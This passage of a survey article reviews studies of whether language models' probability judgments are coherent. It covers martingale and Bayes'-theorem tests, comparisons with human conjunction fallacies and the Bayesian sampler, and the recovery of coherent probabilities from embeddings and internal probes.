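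They also noted that the risk of a lapse grows with the number of steps. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

A model that writes one token at a time defines a single probability distribution over whole texts, so its forecast for the hundredth flip always equals the average of its forecasts given each possible sequence of flips in between. The drift in these experiments therefore does not expose the model to a Dutch book in the usual way. Falck and colleagues instead tested whether the model gives the next flip and a much later one the same probability. A forecaster who thought the coin was wearing out could coherently give them different probabilities, but the order of the flips is irrelevant here, so the drift is a mistake.

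### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one long list, and read each option's probability from the model's token probabilities before every answer. The question doesn't change, so the average probabilities shouldn't depend on the position in the list.

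In Kim and colleagues' main example, an everyday-knowledge question put to Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the early shift. They found a similar benefit across 50 questions from three benchmarks and with a second model, OLMo 3 7B. They also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which reduced the drift further. They conclude that, for this kind of question, the violation is largely temporary.

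Stable predictions can still be inaccurate. On the everyday-knowledge benchmark, Llama answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked normally, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the frequencies in a long list. Starting the list with five independent answers brought its accuracy back to 78%.

Stability is also weak evidence of a considered view, because simple copying can produce it. Suppose a model chooses each new answer at random from those already in its list. If the list contains three A's and one B, the probability of A is 3/4. It rises to 4/5 after another A and falls to 3/5 after a B. The expected probability of A after the next answer is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, so the martingale property holds exactly, whatever the question. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that the list stabilises because the model's earlier answers summarise its uncertainty.

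### Does reasoning entrench the first opinion?

In December 2025, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how a model's opinion changes while it reasons. If the model reasons well, its opinion at one step should not predict the direction of the next change. He and colleagues fit a straight line through many cases,

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant,

and use the slope M as their score. A slope of zero is what Bayesian updating would produce. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which they call belief entrenchment.

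Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed in each reasoning step. Human raters' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 and 0.88.

When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.8 rises by about 0.05 more at each step than a belief of 0.3. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated each other, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

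He and colleagues also found that forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. They did not find this link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The positive scores may also be an artifact of the measurement method. The early part of a written argument often only hints at a conclusion that the later part states. If GPT-4o's ratings go from 0.6 to 0.61 or from 0.4 to 0.39 between the early and later text, the slope is 0.1, even if the model's opinion never changed. But random errors in the early ratings would lower the slope, so the true effect could also be larger than the measured one. The score also misses some violations. If a model's probabilities rose by 0.05 at every step regardless of where they started, the change would be perfectly predictable but the slope would be zero.

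### Two direct tests of Bayes' theorem

Under Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who sees new evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is ten times as likely under the first hypothesis should turn odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 10 to 2.

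Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with short texts. In one, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author, William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers used token probabilities to measure how much the remark shifted a model's odds between the two authors. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the remark after each author's name, which gives the shift that Bayes' theorem requires. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithms of the actual and required shifts over 6,460 cases.

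| Model family | Smaller model: parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Larger model: parameters | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.61 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 billion | 0.505 | 0.340 | 12.00 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 billion | 0.594 | 0.295 | 10.31 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 8.03 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 |
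| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 | 14.77 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. Imran and colleagues tested only models with up to about 15 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

The slope measures how far the models moved relative to how far they should have, so perfect updating would give 1. With a slope of 0.48, a remark that should multiply the odds by 10 typically multiplies them by about 3. All the models seem to have updated too little. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the remarks were much less probable, as pieces of text, than the authors' names. Random variation in the required shifts would also flatten the slope.

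A more basic difficulty is that the test applies the theorem to two different texts, one with the remark before the author's name and one with it after. A model of text can coherently give the two orders different probabilities, since people may write one more often than the other. The test treats the order as irrelevant, which is reasonable if the probabilities represent beliefs about the author.

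Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (November 2025). They used records of patients with and without diabetes. A model first saw some of a patient's measurements, such as blood glucose, and gave the probability that the patient had diabetes (its prior). It then saw the remaining measurements and gave an updated probability (its posterior). The researchers also obtained the model's probability for the remaining measurements if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what its posterior should have been.

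The mean squared difference between the stated and calculated posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pal and colleagues give the largest average difference as 30% in their summary but elsewhere describe the worst result as a mismatch of about 50%. The 50% figure is the square root of 0.25, and it gives large errors more weight than a simple average does. Both figures can be correct if the errors were very large for some patients and small for many others.

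For every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less well than the calculated one, and even less well than the prior, which used only part of the evidence. Pal and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, then read the probability from that letter's token. They tried asking for probabilities in words, but the models often refused. The result therefore shows that these token probabilities were poor guides after an update, but does not necessarily show that the models would reason badly about a patient.

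Pal and colleagues also asked the models to bet on open forecasting questions at market prices. For every model, at most 79% of bets were on the side that its stated probability favoured. The models saw the market's probability when they bet, but not when they stated their own. A sensible forecaster who saw it might move part of the way toward it and bet less, but would have no reason to bet on the other side.

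### Which rule each test checks

Each of these tests can miss errors that another would catch.

| Study | Rule | Source of the numbers | An error the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potash; Yamin and colleagues | A probability equals the weighted average of its conditional probabilities | Written answers | Errors in the weights and the conditional probabilities that cancel out |
| Falck and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | The next item in a list and a later one have the same probability | Continued lists, token probabilities | Copying earlier items in proportion |
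| He and colleagues | An earlier belief does not predict the next change | Another model's ratings of the reasoning | A steady drift in one direction |
| Imran and colleagues | Shifts in the odds are in line with the likelihood ratio | Token probabilities of short texts | Shifts that are always too small by the same factor |
| Pal and colleagues | The posterior equals the prior updated by Bayes' theorem | Token probabilities of one letter | A badly wrong prior that the model updates correctly |

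The studies disagree most clearly about whether larger models update more coherently. Imran and colleagues found that they do, whereas in Pal and colleagues' test the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in how the studies measure coherence explain some of the disagreement. A model that always moved the log-odds half as far as it should would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but could be far from the calculated posterior. Imran and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure may also explain why Fluri and colleagues saw so little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since a measure of error can give a worse score to a model that makes more confident predictions. The studies also tested different kinds of model, which could matter because assistant training can change token probabilities a great deal.

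The studies also disagree about whether posteriors calculated from a model's separate answers are more accurate than those it states directly. Pal and colleagues found that they were for six of seven models, while Potash found no general advantage. Potash's models, unlike Pal and colleagues', could reason before answering, which may have improved their direct answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise found large updating errors without reasoning and small ones with it.

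Recent reasoning models therefore seem to handle conditional probabilities well when the prompt gives all the numbers. The remaining incoherence in Potash's results is mostly in problems that call for judgement, where more reasoning did not reduce it.

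## Comparisons with human probability judgments

People's probability judgments also break the rules of probability. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read a description of a woman, Linda, that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They tended to think she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy and have mathematical theories of what produces such errors, so comparing language models with people may suggest where the models' errors come from.

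### Identities that must equal zero

Counting fallacies shows how often a judge breaks a rule but says little about the cause. The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts instead combined separate judgments into expressions that equal zero for any coherent judge, to see which ones miss and in which direction. One comes from the addition rule:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

This identity is balanced, because it adds two terms and subtracts two. Others add more terms than they subtract:

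- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0 has one extra added term.
- P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 has two.

When people's probability judgments are combined according to these identities, the results average about zero for the balanced identities and are too high for the others. The excess is twice as large with two extra terms as with one. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tests for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. It uses 24 pairs of events, half about the weather, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy or cold, and half about politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first.

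All four models showed the human pattern across eight identities. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1 and compared the mean of the answers with their variance. The relationship was an inverted U, as it is for people, with answers varying most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. This variance was calculated from repeated answers rather than stated by the model, so it doesn't test the rules for stated variances.

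The inverted U is weak evidence of a link with human thinking. For answers between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, the cap on variance described earlier is m × (1 − m), which falls to zero as m approaches 0 or 1. Many sources of scatter would therefore produce a similar curve.

### The Bayesian sampler

One theory of the human pattern is the Bayesian sampler. It assumes that a judge imagines N cases and counts the number x in which the event happens. Because a small sample is unreliable, the judge doesn't report x/N but first adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. The answer is then (x + β) / (N + 2β). If the event's probability in the judge's mind is p, the count averages Np, so the average answer is

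(Np + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8p + 0.1. Every answer moves toward 0.5, a shrinkage like that in the population estimates. The table applies the formula to a judge whose underlying probabilities are coherent.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |
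| Rainy but not cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The balanced identity still holds, since 0.58 + 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.66 = 0. Each answer contains an offset of 0.1, and the two added offsets cancel the two subtracted ones. With one extra added term, one offset is left over, so the sum is 0.58 + 0.18 − 0.66 = 0.10. With two extra terms, the sum is 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.42 − 0.66 = 0.20. In general, each extra term adds β / (N + 2β) to the deviation. A judge who draws no samples always answers 0.5 and so deviates by 0.5 with one extra term and by 1 with two, the largest average deviations the theory allows.

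The Bayesian method leads to incoherence because it starts every question at 50%. "Rainy but not cold" and "rainy and cold" can't both have a probability of 0.5 if "rainy" does too. A coherent Bayesian would spread the two imaginary cases evenly over the four kinds of day, so that "cold but not rainy" starts at 25% and "rainy or cold" at 75%. The average answers in the identity with one extra term would then give 0.58 + 0.13 − 0.71 = 0. Shrinkage therefore causes incoherence here only because the judge shrinks each answer separately toward the same value.

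### Noise in counting

Costello and Watts have a rival theory, in which the judge reports the plain share x/N but sometimes misreads a sample. If this happens with probability d, the judge counts the event as happening with probability

(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d) × p + d.

For d = 0.1, this average is again 0.8p + 0.1. Setting d to β / (N + 2β) always gives the same averages as the Bayesian sampler, so the identities can't distinguish the two theories.

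The scatter of the answers could distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noisy counter. If the judge considers an event impossible, the Bayesian sampler with N = 8 and β = 1 counts zero cases every time and always answers 0.1. The noisy counter also averages 0.1, but it sometimes counts a case by mistake, so its answers have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Measuring this difference would take many repeated answers about very improbable events.

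Neither theory explains the Linda problem without a further assumption, because moving all answers toward 0.5 by the same rule keeps their average order. Both can explain it if people take fewer samples, or make more counting errors, when judging a combination. Suppose B has an underlying probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has one of 0.05. If people take eight samples for B and three for "A and B", the average answer is 0.18 for B and (3 × 0.05 + 1) / 5 = 0.23 for the combination.

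Zhu and Griffiths found that their results fit both theories but favoured the Bayesian sampler because of how language models work. Another theorem of de Finetti's shows that predicting the next item in a sequence whose order doesn't matter is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden probability. They treat the question as the evidence and the model's number as the resulting estimate, though they accept that word order matters in text. Their argument doesn't explain why a model would start every question at 50%, an assumption the theory needs to produce the deviations. Ordinary caution about extreme answers would produce the same deviations.

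Only some of the newer results in earlier sections fit a pull toward 50%. With such a pull, the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1 on average, but those of three exclusive labels add up to more than 1. As expected, Jev's separate answers for three labels added up to 1.14 on average. But Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for opposite statements added up to only 0.736, which neither theory can explain.

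### GPT-5 on the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with GPT-5. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues had asked Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions in the role of each of 553 participants, with the same age, gender, education and home state.

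| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these rated above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these rated below both | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average miss when the two candidates' chances in a state should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss when the four possible results in two states should add up to 1 | 1.25 | 0.001 |

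The people's average miss of 1.25 is too large even for the Bayesian sampler. The theory allows an average miss of at most 1, however few samples a judge draws. A judge who answered 50% for all four results would miss by that amount.

Two features of the test favoured GPT-5. It could see its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single results came first, so it could always check its earlier answer about the other candidate. But the human participants also judged those six together, and they still missed by 0.25. GPT-5 also ran at its default level of reasoning, although the instructions asked for first impressions, so the comparison is partly between quick intuition and calculation.

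Knowing who won doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 avoid the fallacies. When Imannezhad and colleagues used 100 of the roles to ask about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, its fallacy rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or".

People who made more errors with "and" did not tend to make more with "or" (correlation 0.03), but for GPT-5 the correlation was 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that one mechanism causes both errors in GPT-5. They compare it to "quantum" theories of judgment, which use the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how thinking about one event changes the judgment of the next. They warn that GPT-5's very low error rates might have produced the correlation.

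The balanced identity offers a simpler explanation. Rearranging it gives

P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B).

If a judge's answers satisfy this equation, the probability of "A and B" exceeds that of A by as much as the probability of "A or B" falls short of that of B. For example, a judge might give A 0.30, B 0.60, "A and B" 0.35 and "A or B" 0.55, committing both fallacies by 0.05 each. GPT-5 would produce this pattern if it estimated "A and B" poorly and then correctly calculated "A or B" from that estimate. The two fallacies would then be equally common, and GPT-5's rates are almost identical, at 18.8% and 18.7%.

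### Linda-style problems in late 2026

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested six model settings on 20 new descriptions in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees. The models judged how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club (A), to drive a long-haul truck (B), and to do both. The table shows by how many percentage points the average answer for "A and B" exceeded the average for B. A positive figure indicates a conjunction fallacy.

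| Model | Separate queries | Joint query | Separate queries, five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | −2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +0.1 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +9.6 | −7.8 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 | +8.4 |

Only the two older open models clearly showed the human error on average, and they did so only in separate queries. A model with a negative average can still commit the fallacy on individual descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B's result is surprising because it was the most coherent of the 15 models in the stock-return test. However, that test mostly required counting past returns, which isn't possible with a character sketch.

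The last column shows the results of a possible remedy. People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several guesses of their own, so Jhang asked the models for five estimates with weights. For the statement that Tomasz both drives a truck and belongs to the club, GPT-6.1 Sol's single answer was 2%, and its five estimates, from 0.5% to 5%, had a weighted average of 1.925%. Asking for weighted estimates did not reliably change the size of the fallacy in any setting. In a later experiment, four models with their reasoning mode off solved problems that required Bayes' theorem. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points with a single estimate and 10.5 with weighted estimates, but 0.8 when they were prompted to work through the arithmetic first.

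Other well-known human errors were absent or reversed. People often neglect base rates, such as how rare a disease is, when they interpret a test result. When the prompt laid out the numbers clearly, all six settings answered such problems with an average error below 0.03 percentage points. People who learn an outcome also tend to overstate how predictable it was. Jhang told the models an outcome and asked them to set it aside and judge its probability from the situation alone. Five settings gave it a probability that was 1.9 to 7.8 points lower on average than when they hadn't been told the outcome, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no shift. The models may have overcorrected, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

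### Shared mechanism or imitation?

Language models might make human-like errors because they compute probabilities in a similar way to people, or because they learned from text by people who make those errors. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) argued for the second explanation. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts both people's correct responses and their mistakes. The models' outputs matched the predictions in 59%, 77% and 75% of cases, respectively. Koralus suggested that more advanced models might become more prone to human-like mistakes. According to the theory, the same patterns of thought produce good and bad reasoning, so a model could learn the mistakes even from sound arguments.

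The 2026 results go against that prediction, since the strongest models now make fewer of these mistakes. Imitation could still have caused the earlier errors, because developers now also train models to reach correct answers by reasoning, which could override habits learned from text.

Changing the wording of a problem gives more direct evidence. In a 2024 experiment cited by Jhang, Chadimová and colleagues replaced the suggestive words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless strings, and the models made fewer errors. A uniform pull toward 50% would not depend on those words, so associations between words must have contributed. But this doesn't settle the question either, because a stereotype also misleads people in the original problem.

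The direction of the errors is evidence against a single shared mechanism. Models respond to known outcomes in the opposite way from people, and in Potash's tests Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to answer too high where Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to answer too low. The models' estimates in the 2024 study were pulled toward the middle, as people's are, but many different processes could produce that pattern, so it doesn't show that models and people judge probabilities in the same way.

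Whether models reason before answering seems to matter more than how closely they resemble people. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people with current models on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. This is consistent with Jhang's experiment, in which working through the arithmetic helped greatly, and it suggests that the human-like pattern of 2024 arose partly because the models had to answer with only a number.

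## What incoherence reveals about a model's internal picture of the world

Andrews and Sarkar suspect that people who use a language model's forecasts implicitly trust that they come from a coherent world model. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they depend on each other, which can be used to answer many questions. If a language model held one probability distribution over everything a test asks about, and reported it without error, its answers would always be coherent. Incoherent answers therefore show that the model lacks such a distribution or reports it with error, but they don't show which.

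### Four readings of incoherent answers

Incoherent answers could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may have no single distribution behind its answers, because it produces each one by whatever method the question suggests. It may have a single distribution but report it with random errors or a systematic distortion. Each answer may be a sound estimate given its own prompt, and the answers conflict because the prompts contain different facts. Finally, the model may encode how the quantities are linked but use the links only when the questions are asked together.

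| Reading | Averaging repeated separate answers | Putting the same facts in every query | Asking everything in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single distribution | Mismatch remains | Mismatch remains | Numbers may agree without becoming more accurate |
| One distribution, noisy readout | Mismatch shrinks toward zero if the errors are random | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Sound separate estimates | Mismatch remains | Mismatch disappears | Mismatch disappears, and accuracy holds or improves |
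| Links known but unused | Mismatch remains | Mismatch remains | Mismatch disappears, and accuracy usually improves |

### Do the mismatches average out?

Random errors are not the main cause of the incoherence in the stock and census tests. Averaging repeated answers removed only a modest part of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about stocks. In the larger census experiment by Shah and colleagues, the median mismatch was more than twice the 97.5th percentile of what noise alone would produce.

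Potash found clear persistent incoherence in only four of seven models. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the four, the incoherence was larger on problems that stated every probability (0.36 in log-odds) than on problems that used words such as "usually" (0.19), so vague wording can't explain most of it.

A regular distortion is harder to rule out, because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has a coherent distribution but reports 0.8p + 0.1 instead of each probability p, as in the Bayesian sampler. In its distribution, a pump has a worn bearing with probability 0.8, and fails with probability 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.1 if not. The probability of failure is therefore 0.74, which the model reports as 0.692. But its reported answers to the other questions imply 0.74 × 0.82 + 0.26 × 0.18 = 0.654, which is 0.038 lower. If a worn bearing made failure unlikely instead, with the 0.9 and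 0.1 swapped, the direct answer would be 0.038 lower than the implied one.

A single distortion can produce mismatches in both directions. So although Potash found that most persistent incoherence varied from problem to problem, the models may still have had a single distribution and distorted it when they answered. But they made almost no errors on the fault and source problems that gave all the numbers, so they can't have distorted every answer in the same way. If we allow distortions of any form, we can reconcile any set of answers with one underlying distribution, and this explanation no longer makes predictions.

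### Do the same facts produce the same picture?

In the census study, differences between the prompts could explain much of the mismatch, since ordinary regressions given the same limited facts made errors of similar size. The models also seem to have estimated the figures for tracts and block groups, although they remembered the county's population. All three models in the larger experiment gave Cook County's exact 2020 population in every run, but for each model and quantity, at most 3 of roughly 890 answers about tracts and at most 14 of roughly 2,880 answers about block groups matched the census count.

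In the smaller experiment, settings with larger mismatches tended to have larger errors on tracts (rank correlation 0.83 across the nine settings), which also fits this reading. An estimator with less information about individual places has to rely more on typical sizes, which makes it less accurate and, as explained earlier, less likely to produce answers that add up. But poor general ability could have the same two effects.

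Missing facts can't explain the results of Potash or of Andrews and Sarkar, because their queries about a given problem or stock all contained the same information. An ideal forecaster would have given coherent answers in both studies.

Even when every session presents the same facts, the model has to repeat the calculation in each one. GPT-OSS-120B apparently counted the same returns in separate sessions and got different totals. We could say that it failed to form a single picture of the stock, or that it formed one and misread it. The data don't support one description over the other, because the model may have had no picture of the stock beyond the list in its prompt.

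### What joint queries add

In Andrews and Sarkar's test, asking several questions together improved coherence only when the questions were closely related. We would expect this from a model that has learned the rules but applies them only when it detects the link between the questions.

The census results show why better agreement isn't enough to establish this reading. Block-group errors rose with joint queries in all three settings of the larger experiment. On the log scale used earlier, the median population error rose from 0.179 to 0.235 for gpt-6.1-sol, from 0.278 to 0.355 for gpt-6-luna and from 0.268 to 0.302 for gpt-5.4. If the models had merely failed to connect things they knew, joint queries should have let them combine that knowledge and improve their answers.

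The models followed the additivity rule by dividing up a total they had chosen, but they lost some of the local information in their separate answers.

The models may therefore have a different distribution for each context. Dragonevskiy's example of a text with two authors shows how this could happen. If each author's claims are coherent, a model that weights the authors by their probability given the style will also be coherent within that style, because a weighted average of coherent probabilities is coherent. The conflict appears only when someone compares answers across styles. Dragonevskiy argues that more data or a larger model would not remove it, since ordinary training on text never compares answers to the same question in different contexts. The same would apply to differences between languages or question formats if the model has learned to associate them with different authors.

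### Limits of inference from answers alone

Whether a model's answers add up reveals little about the information behind them, as two simple programs show. The first stores the exact population of every tract and block group but adds a random error to each figure before printing it, so its answers don't add up even though the stored figures are correct. The second uses the crude density method from the census study, which always gives answers that add up, although the only information it has about any particular place is its area.

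Real models' answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For Tract 6609 in Chicago, the sum of gpt-6.1-sol's block-group answers differed from its tract answer by only 4.2%, but both totals were about 40% below the census figure. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain of a single outcome, and this forecaster is coherent too. They therefore describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

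Incoherent answers are weak evidence against a world model, but stronger evidence against the narrower claim that a particular set of answers came from one distribution with little error. Dragonevskiy cites several studies which found that next-word predictors contain representations of the world and that these representations influence their output. A model could represent where cities lie, for example, without assigning consistent probabilities to every statement about them.

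### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

Researchers can look for coherent probabilities inside the network instead of in its answers. Each token of a prompt has an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model revises from layer to layer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried to extract probabilities from the embeddings of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They used 1,728 questions about dice, such as how likely a six-sided die is to land on 5, and paired each with a question about the opposite event.

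They took the embedding of the last token of each question from the final layer. They then trained a separate network, called a variational autoencoder, in two alternating steps:

1. One part of the network compresses the embedding to ten numbers, and another part reconstructs the embedding from them.
2. The network flips the sign of the first of the ten numbers, keeps the other nine, and tries to produce the embedding of the opposite question.

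The second step makes the first number capture whatever distinguishes an event from its opposite. Zhu and colleagues interpret this number as the event's log-odds, because the log-odds of an event and its opposite also differ only in sign. If the number is z, the recovered probability is e^z / (1 + e^z). The two probabilities add to 1 whenever the two questions produce exactly opposite values of z. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's own answers.

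The table shows the results for 480 new dice events. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The last column is the mean squared difference from the true probabilities.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with true probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
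| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear formula fitted to the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |
| Both events in one prompt, with reasoning | About 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no closer to the truth. The accuracy figures therefore give little support to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the model may lose important information when it puts a probability into words. Dividing each written answer by the pair's total made the written answers at least as coherent as the recovered probabilities, without access to the network. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the recovery method reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 but again did not improve accuracy.

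Part of the gain may also come from removing noise. The researchers sampled the written answers at temperature 1, whereas computing the embedding of a question involves no random choice. The recovered probabilities correlated at 0.90 with the written ones, which is unsurprising because the model uses the final embedding of the question to choose the first token of its answer.

The best results came from showing Gemma both events in one prompt and letting it reason. This changed two things at once, so the joint format alone may not explain the improvement. Dice probabilities are also easy to work out in writing, so the model could have calculated them without having good estimates beforehand.

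### The circularity of imposing the rules

On the training questions, the method finds coherence largely because the researchers built it in. But incoherence was also low on new questions, where the network had to give roughly opposite numbers to pairs it hadn't seen. The embeddings must therefore contain some feature that reliably changes sign between an event and its opposite.

But the feature need not be a probability. It could, for example, partly record whether the question uses "greater than" or "at most". Results from other layers of Gemma show that coherence is a poor guide to whether a feature is a probability. On the training questions, the figures recovered from the final layer had an incoherence of 0.023 and a correlation of 0.83 with the true probabilities. Those from layer 10 had a lower incoherence, 0.014, but their correlation was −0.47.

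The negative sign points to another limitation. Swapping the recovered probabilities of every event and its opposite would leave their sums unchanged, so the rule can't determine which probability belongs to which event. A researcher needs outside information to decide, such as some true probabilities or the model's answers. In the middle layers of Gemma, the method picked the wrong direction.

A less circular test would impose one rule and then check others, such as the addition rule for "or". Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the method to conditional probabilities and editing the recovered number inside the model to see whether the model's answers change. That edit would show whether the model uses the number when it answers.

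### Coherence among internal estimates

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) reported a test that did not force the internal estimates to be coherent. The test covered 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and used statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Some statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

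For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. Another probe did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they used, a conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, like a called-off bet. Otherwise, it has the same status as P.

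A conditional can therefore be true only if P is true, so it can't be more probable than P. Dies and colleagues checked this limit and three similar ones for each pair of statements. No model satisfied all four for more than 0.21% of the pairs in any subject area.

This figure is less damning than it sounds, because the test is very strict when the probe is confident that x isn't false. If x has a 0.02 probability of being false, the four limits together require the conditional's probability of being true to equal P's or be at most 0.02 below it. A tiny measurement error in the wrong direction is enough to fail the test. Dies and colleagues also measured how far the estimates were from the nearest coherent ones. The typical distance was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

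Some of the near-coherence may come from the conditional probe, because Dies and colleagues trained it on labels that followed the logic they later tested. A different type of probe gave less coherent estimates. They do not treat the probe's outputs as a uniquely defined set of beliefs. The study is good evidence that these internal estimates are rarely exactly coherent, but it can't separate errors in the model from errors in the probes.

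The internal estimates have some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if its probability stays above a threshold when the belief is combined with most other statements that the model doesn't reject. They matched beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. How well a belief holds up when challenged therefore seems to depend on how the model relates it to other statements, as well as on how probable the model rates it alone.

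### When statements and predictions disagree

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that open models stated for simple random events with the distributions implied by their other outputs. The models could output the correct probability of 1/6 for each face of a fair die. But when the researchers gave them an unfinished text ending with "The die lands on face", the token probabilities strongly favoured 1.

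When a model completes a text, it predicts what an author would write, and authors may mention some numbers more often than others. The result therefore need not reflect a conflict between two beliefs about dice. It does show that a model can know a distribution without following it when writing about a random event.

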